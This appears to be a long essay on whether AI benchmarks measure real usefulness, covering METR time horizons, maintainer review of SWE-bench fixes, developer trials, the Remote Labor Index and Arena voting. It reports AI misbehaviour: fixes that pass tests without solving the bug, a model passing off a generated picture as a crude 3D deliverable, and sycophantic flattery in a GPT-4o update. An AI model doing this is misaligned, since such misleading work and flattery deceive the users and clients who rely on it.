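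The exponential is still an empirical finding, because METR timed people separately from the models and success might have depended on human time in some other way. Lewis suggests that the exponential arises because the time people need multiplies as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls 7 × 8 at once, a child has to work it out, and either might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that takes a doctoral student an hour. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as its paid testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code.

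### One version step against all of history

Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this absurd and concludes that capability must grow more slowly than the horizon.

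The two figures are very uncertain. An earlier estimate for Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026), and one of the horizon paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the step to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds everything before it.

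One reply is that time is what matters in practice. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a model that can finish eight-hour tasks can take on jobs that one limited to four-hour tasks can't. A company whose sales double every year sells more in the latest year than in all its earlier years combined, and there is nothing absurd about that. On this view, "the horizon doubled" is a sound statement about task length, which is measured in minutes and has a true zero, and it doesn't need to be translated into a claim about capability.

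The reply works as a defence of the horizon as a measure of task length, but less well as a defence of it as a measure of useful work, a reading METR itself warns against. An extra hour of horizon has no fixed value across different kinds of work. Doubling the horizon also does not double how much work a model can automate, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Some work isn't worth handing to a model until it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and the models' success at it. METR's horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

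### Whether the two trends confirm each other

Both the index and the time horizon rose faster from 2024 onwards, but they may not be fully independent signs of acceleration. A model's horizon can be approximated from the share of tasks it completes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons calculated from overall success rates alone usually come within 25% of those from the full method. In Lewis's analysis, each rise of six percentage points in the success rate roughly doubles the horizon.

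The mix of tasks can therefore bend this trend too. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions that take a person only seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project is roughly a chain of small actions that must all succeed. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it finishes the project 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time. A small improvement on each step therefore greatly improves the success rate on whole projects. Lewis points out that the trend turns upwards at about the point where the leading models could already do the short tasks and further gains came from the long ones.

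A single curve fitted to both groups of tasks can also lower a model's horizon when the model does better on short tasks. When Lewis's analysis counts all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, the model's horizon falls by about 25%. Those failures had been flattening the curve, and without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This flaw matters far more for comparing two models than for measuring a trend over several years.

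METR defends its estimate of the doubling time by pointing out that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in timing them hardly change the long-term trend. The estimates for recent models are less certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR now describes values above 16 hours as unreliable. There is strong evidence of rapid growth since 2019, but considerably weaker evidence that the growth sped up in 2024.

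### Test conditions and faulty tasks

Scores can change a lot without any change in the model. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view over a long task.

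The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score is closer to what the model can do when it is well set up, but it is partly due to the software around the model. A chart that used the standard harness for last year's model and the other harness for this year's would make the effect of the software look like progress in the model. On the logistic curve, the distance between these two scores is more than twice the distance between 27% and 88%.

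Faulty tasks also distort scores. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of work on real software projects, are broken. If all of these reject correct solutions, a flawless programmer would score about 70%, and about three-quarters of the failures of a model scoring 60% would be due to broken tasks. As models improved further, their scores would level off, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in progress. If some of the broken tasks accept wrong solutions instead, weak models would score too high. In both cases, a gap of a few points between two leading models could reflect the faults more than a difference in programming ability.

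Faulty tasks are a bigger problem at high standards of reliability. METR explains that if they kept every model from scoring above 98%, its estimate of the 99% time horizon would be zero for all of them.

### Whether one test predicts another

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether a repaired benchmark is a better guide to what a model can do elsewhere. Their subject was common sense, the everyday knowledge of people and objects that speakers leave unstated. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on a revised version of each, with problem questions removed or reworded. They then gave the models eight other tasks that call for the same kind of knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

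The commonsense benchmarks consistently predicted results on only two of the eight tasks. In one, the model must say what a person with mistaken information will believe, and in the other it must keep track of physical objects through a short story. Across all the comparisons, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of six places. Ranking 23 models at random would give an average difference of between seven and eight places.

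Repairing the benchmarks didn't help, since most of the revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, which predicted the false-belief results far worse than the original did, with a rank correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88. The benchmarks' labels are also a poor guide to what their scores predict. The benchmark about social situations predicted social tasks better than it predicted other tasks, but no better than the other commonsense benchmarks did. Overall, benchmarks correlated less closely with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas.

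Some of the predictive power may have come from general ability. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant, though 23 models is a small sample for so many controls. They also tried to predict each family's results using data from the other five. For the false-belief task, predictions based on size and the unrelated benchmarks were worse than guessing the average, but with the commonsense scores added, they accounted for 48% of the variation in accuracy. For the physical task, adding the commonsense scores raised the figure from 4% to 45%. The commonsense scores seem to contain information that size and the unrelated benchmarks don't, but it helps predict results on few tasks.

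The models in this study are small or medium-sized and well behind the current leaders, and the eight tasks are short tests rather than real work. Some of the tests also have very few questions. With 31 questions, luck alone can easily move a model's score by nine percentage points, which would hide a real correlation. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results on the task about what speakers imply. That task had about 120 questions, and under one of the two scoring methods, models that did better on several commonsense benchmarks tended to do worse on it. A company that wanted a model to understand its customers' hints would have learned little from these rankings, and probably more from trying a few models on a hundred of its own messages.

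## Usefulness to the person who has the task

A company that tries a model on a hundred of its own customer messages finds out how often the model answers correctly, but that isn't enough to justify using it. Someone still has to read each answer before it goes out and placate any customer who receives a wrong one. If this takes longer than writing the answers by hand, even a fairly accurate model is a waste of time.

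### A formula for usefulness

In minutes saved per task, usefulness (benefit minus the costs of failure and checking) is:

U = pV − (1 − p)R − C

Here p is the share of tasks the model gets right, and V is the time a person would need to do the task alone. R is how much worse off the person is after a failure than if they had never asked the model. C is the time it takes to check an answer. The person spends C on every task, because they can't know in advance which answers are wrong.

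Suppose two hypothetical models, Terse and Wordy, each solve 70% of tasks that would take a person 60 minutes. Each failure takes 40 minutes to repair, after which the person still has to do the task. Before subtracting the time spent checking answers, both models save an average of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 minutes a task. Terse's answers take 10 minutes to check and Wordy's take 25, so Terse saves 20 minutes a task and Wordy saves 5, although a benchmark would score them the same. Wordy would have to solve 85% of the tasks to be as useful as Terse, and if it solved fewer than 65%, its users would be better off without it.

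An attempt that a benchmark would record as a failure is sometimes a good start. If the person can fix it and finish the task in 15 minutes, they are 45 minutes ahead, and R is −45.

The formula assumes that people always check and that checking catches every mistake. Checking is worthwhile if the damage from an unnoticed mistake exceeds R + C/(1 − p), which for Wordy is 123 minutes. If Wordy improved to 95%, the threshold would rise to 540 minutes, because its user would have to check twenty answers, on average, to catch one mistake. People therefore have good reason to check a better model less often, and a larger share of its mistakes then goes unnoticed.

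Models also cost money. Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to earn its leading score on Artificial Analysis's index, according to figures relayed in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Someone who makes $60 an hour earns that amount in about 27 minutes, which is more time than Terse saves. But a law firm that leaves documents for the model overnight won't mind the wait, and the fee is trivial compared with two days of a specialist's work. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but doesn't expect it to be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

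Saving time today can also leave a person worse off later. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define utility as the change in what a person can achieve because they used an AI system. The baseline can be what the same person could do today without help, or what they could do before they ever used the system. A student who writes better essays with a model but has stopped learning to write gains against one baseline and may lose against the other. Mondal and Bhardwaj would report each kind of gain and loss separately for each group of users, because an average can hide harm to some users.

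One list has 28 cases in which systems that did well on standard measures disappointed in use. In one case, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had performed well in internal validation. In use, it missed 67% of cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients, so staff had to do a lot of checking for little benefit. The list can't show how often this happens, because it includes only failures.

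### What maintainers would accept

On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, a model gets credit for a fix if the repaired software passes a set of automated tests. In a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the shared version. METR published a comparison of these two standards in March 2026.

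METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. As in their normal work, they either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave the main reason, though METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

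Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with decisions their project made years ago, so METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models' scores on the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers (34.9 points without the adjustment). The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests into the shared code. Some of the gap could be a matter of taste, since the maintainers considered most of the human changes they rejected nearly good enough. But when METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way to acceptance as a success, the models' scores were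 still only about half their test scores.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug, or fixed it and broke something else. Others worked but were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. These failures have very different values of R. A maintainer may be able to tidy a clumsy fix in minutes, whereas a fix that passes the tests without solving the problem can cause trouble for months if nobody notices.

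The maintainers' reasons also show progress that isn't visible in the acceptance rates. Acceptance hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many problems where the older model's code failed the tests, the newer model's code was rejected only for poor quality. By the formula, that makes the newer model more useful even at the same p. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Judging by the maintainers' reasons, GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models.

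There is strong evidence that the tests overstated how many changes a maintainer would accept, but the evidence that the overstatement was growing is weak, and METR is less sure of it. Maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at release. The trend did not hold at all in scikit-learn.

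METR also does not conclude from the gap that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might well have fixed many of the style problems. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and later models may do better. METR also assumed that every change that failed the tests deserved to fail, although faulty tests can reject good changes. When maintainers looked at a sample of the failed changes, they found a good one for only 1 of 27 problems.

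### Whether developers finish sooner

A fairer test of usefulness would time people working with and without AI. METR did this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. One developer, Domenic, was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript.

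Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them faster. The leading models could by then solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help, so forecasters who relied on the benchmark had expected a speed-up. But a developer who knows a project well needs less time to do a task unaided, which makes V small, and the developer still has to check what the model wrote.

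This result is now out of date. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and this time it estimated a time saving, of 18% for developers who had also been in the original trial and 4% for new recruits (METR, 2026). The intervals around both estimates include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would make them do half of their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would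 have helped most, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Consistent with this, an independent analysis of METR's data estimated a saving of 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% over the whole sample.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. But the developers in the first trial also felt faster when they weren't, so users can like a tool that doesn't save them time.

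Faster programmers don't necessarily release software sooner. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach argues that deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it still hold teams back. If writing code takes up 30% of the time between an idea and its release, doubling the speed of writing shortens that time by only 15%, and by less if reviewers now have more code to read. Dubach also cites DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked the adoption of AI to more frequent delivery and less stable software. This is consistent with AI causing both effects, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be, because teams that adopt AI also differ from other teams in other ways.

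### A security product that stopped improving

AI can be useful for a task even when a new model is no more useful than the last one. In March 2025, the co-founder of a start-up complained online that few recent models had improved its product, which searched customers' code for security holes. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had improved the results immediately. Two later versions of Claude Sonnet helped a little, but the other new models, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made no significant difference. Founders in other industries described the same pattern of impressive benchmark scores followed by mediocre results.

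The founder suspected that developers were training models on the test questions. A reader replied that the search company Kagi tested models on its own unpublished questions and ranked them much as public benchmarks did. A Google DeepMind employee said the company worked hard to keep test questions out of its training data, but thought that developers' efforts to raise scores on well-known benchmarks had made those scores a poor guide to usefulness.

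The founder's next explanation was similar. Most benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained puzzles, while the product needed a model to navigate a codebase too large to read at once and work out what the software was supposed to protect. One reader suggested that the work might be too long for the models of the time, in which case real progress would not be visible until a model became good enough.

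The founder's remaining explanation was that the models were capable enough but had learned to sound clever in conversation. When told to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a running service, they kept reporting hypothetical ones. This is a minor nuisance in a chat, but an overworked security engineer has to check every false alarm. A model that finds more real flaws can therefore still be less useful if it also reports many false ones.

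Several readers blamed the set-up, saying that reasoning models needed different instructions and different software around them. One, who did the same kind of security work and had seen the same disappointing results, reduced false alarms by making the model supply an input that triggered the flaw. A separate program then checked that the input reached the faulty line. By contrast, a reader at a market research firm said that in six months AI had gone from a modest help to something that could automate about half of the firm's work. These are impressions from people's own businesses, so they cannot show what was typical.

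Later models are much better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the scores were 42.4% and 30.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, without the safeguards it uses in production, so an ordinary customer may get weaker results. These are also benchmark scores, the kind of evidence the founder distrusted. But a working attack proves that a flaw is real, so an engineer who receives one has far less to check. The claim that new models add nothing to security work would be hard to defend today, even if some products still gain little from them.

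### Paid work as the test

Some benchmarks use work that people are paid to do, which brings them closer to measuring usefulness. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) cited a win rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. Either figure would be impressive as a success rate, but GDPval doesn't measure how long a client would need to find the failures or how much those failures would cost.

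More recent results come from GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the benchmark, which gives models chess-style ratings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on tests of business workflows and of reasoning over professional documents. Under the usual chess formula, a 45-point gap means the older model's work would win about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped before its work was as good as it could make it.

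The Remote Labor Index tests models on complete freelance projects, from architecture and video animation to data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

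The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The models did best at sound, images, reports and looking up data. They did worst on projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house, and often made mistakes in programming.

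This is very fast progress on work that clients paid for, but the savings depend on more than the automation rate. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of around $580 for the human work. At the November rate, with the same budget, each would cost about $360. The client would also have to sort the acceptable results from the rest, and would do much better to give the model only the kinds of job it is good at.

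Telling good work from bad can be difficult. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save on human evaluators, and tuned it to agree with them on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it has some use in tracking progress, but a client who relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

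On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed for a job went up, unlike on METR's software tasks. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish other jobs that would take a person hours.

Even the 41.3% figure comes from tasks with a clear brief and all the files supplied. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model can take over a whole profession. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard the organisation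 expects of its employees. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, but the people who judged the models' output knew exactly what they needed.

### The same request in other words

Benchmarks usually give each question in one wording, while users word the same request in many ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how much this matters. They had a model rewrite questions from six benchmarks without changing their meaning, used other models to check the rewrites, and gave each question to more than twenty models in at least five wordings.

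For each question, A is the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. The average of A over all questions is the model's ordinary success rate, but two other averages depend on how the successes are spread:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@5 is the chance that at least one of five wordings gets a correct answer, and Reliable@5 is the chance that all five do. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, both measures are 60%. A model that answers every question correctly in 60% of wordings has the same average accuracy, but its Access@5 is 99% and its Reliable@5 is 8%.

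Whether Access@5 or Reliable@5 is more useful depends on how hard it is to check answers. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can try again until something passes, so Access@5 matters more. Someone who sends answers straight to customers needs a model with high Reliable@5. Faghih and colleagues found that, among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders about half of the time. On a test of using software tools, GPT-5.4 mini was 9.6 points ahead of a small Qwen model on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5.

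Some of this could have come from randomness in how models produce text, which can change an answer even when the prompt stays the same. To check, Faghih and colleagues also gave four models the same prompts repeatedly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from one Qwen model differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the prompt's wording was the same and 17.2% when it changed. The same pattern appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons.

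A new version can therefore score about the same as the old one and still be noticeably different to use. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 3 points, but it lowered the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points. On school arithmetic, reasoning first made the models more dependable, and by more than one would expect from the gain in accuracy. Most of the models in the study are small or old, and a model wrote the reworded questions, which may not resemble what users type. The leading models may be more consistent, but a single score on fixed wordings could not show it.

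### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

AI models may seem less useful than they are because people haven't learned to use them. New technologies take years to spread, and companies have to reorganise before they benefit. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven of them showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. Slow adoption would produce that result even if the models were extremely useful, but so would quick adoption of models that weren't, and the two are hard to distinguish using national statistics.

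Slow adoption can't explain the results for people who were already using the models. The developers in METR's first trial had access to the tools and still took longer, though they might have done better with more practice. Slow adoption doesn't explain the maintainers' rejections either, because those concern the quality of the finished code.

Poor set-up is a better explanation. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the rejected changes, and the Center for AI Safety improved its results by adding a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it is corrected. Someone who gives a model a one-line request and no feedback will get worse work than the model can produce. But building a good set-up takes time and money, which the person with the task has to take into account. A highly capable model that needs an expert to set it up may not be worth using for a small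 business with forty invoices a month.

The reply is also too strong if it means that the models make no difference. In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 ran in the same software with the same tools, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because its tokens cost more. Comparisons with the older results are less clear because the Center for AI Safety had changed both the models and the set-up. Running the 2025 models in the 2026 set-up would show how much of the rise from 2.5% is due to each.

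## Quality as users judge it

Most people who use a chatbot read an answer and decide whether they like it, rather than timing their work or counting the repairs as METR's researchers did. Developers collect millions of these judgments to compare and train models.

Suppose a tenant asks two models to summarise a lease. The first writes friendly bullet points but leaves out the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent in March. The second includes the clause in a dense paragraph. The tenant, who hasn't read the lease, may well prefer the first. The second is the better summary, because a good summary contains what matters in the original, whether or not the reader can tell. But it is only useful if the tenant reads the paragraph and plans for a possible increase.

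A preferred answer is one that somebody chose over another answer. A useful answer leaves the user better off, and a good one meets the standards for that kind of work.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and an annualised run rate of $100 million.

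Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here β is a model's strength, σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and R is the strength converted to a chess-style rating. If model A is rated 1,500 and model B 1,400, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's chance of winning a vote is 1/1.56, or 64%. As in the index, the result depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

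*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, explains how to estimate each model's strength. Each vote records which model was on the left, which was on the right and which won. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

The resulting preference score measures how often people choose a model, not how much better its answers are. If model A's answers were only slightly better than model B's but every voter noticed, A would win every time. The method also assumes that preferences form a single order, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Votes can violate this assumption when programmers, novelists and students want different things.

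### What moves votes besides substance

People tend to vote for longer answers. To separate the effect of length from the quality of the models, LMSYS added length to the regression as an extra variable and estimated its effect alongside the models' strengths. It divided each difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 is a small difference and 40 against 20 is a large one. It treated headers, bold text and lists in the same way.

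Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. When it adjusted for all four features, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

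This adjustment can overcorrect. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, those answers may deserve to win, but the regression can attribute some of the wins to length. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and hoped to run randomised trials. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in search, so the site went back to the unadjusted method for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

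Users' preferences also vary with the tone of an answer. Arena used a language model to label tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a gap of 100 rating points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be mocked. Arena did not assign tones at random, so some of the advantage of cheerful answers may come from their content.

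Factors unrelated to the answer itself also influence votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

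Mistakes that voters don't notice are harder to correct for. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The paper proposed rating different qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the judgements of language-model evaluators, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers. Asking people to grade accuracy separately may not help if they don't know the facts.

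### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

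Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model and each score had a standard error of 11 points, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

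In its reply, Arena pointed out that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new users vote. Singh and colleagues had found larger gains in a simulation, but these depended on how much variation they assumed in the variants' scores. Their paper also reports the gains inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

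Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but the variants may also differ in how much Arena's voters like them, and fresh votes don't remove that difference. Arena regards the resulting gains as real improvements in the model, which they are if voters reward better answers. But if voters reward length and cheerfulness, private testing helps a developer select a variant for those traits.

This concern arose in practice with Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public. The customised version was among the models that fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

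Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributes its data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. This matters because developers can train on the data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

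Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would reward the training as much. The objection is fair even though ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena does, because the two rankings could still differ for a model trained for the style of one test.

The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs, and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

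Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release, which deals with lucky scores from private testing. However, the changes Arena announced in its reply to the paper did not include the paper's first recommendation, which was to stop developers from withholding the scores of variants they decide not to release.

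### Flattery

Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. Models can learn it from user feedback, because developers commonly train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Any bias in those preferences can carry over to the chatbot. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% biased data was enough to create a significant preference for particular formats.

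OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed whatever they told it, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

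The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Users may have missed the problem at first because a single compliment is pleasant, and it takes several conversations to notice that the model compliments everything.

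In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who got the sycophantic version rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

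This is good evidence that users can give higher ratings to advice that is worse for them, since participants who were in the wrong got worse advice and liked it more. It isn't conclusive, because some participants may have been right about their conflicts, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and left them more certain. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so asking users to report bias would not have revealed the problem. One-sided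 facts mainly caused the shift in opinion, but participants enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation, so a developer could make a chatbot less one-sided without making it cold.

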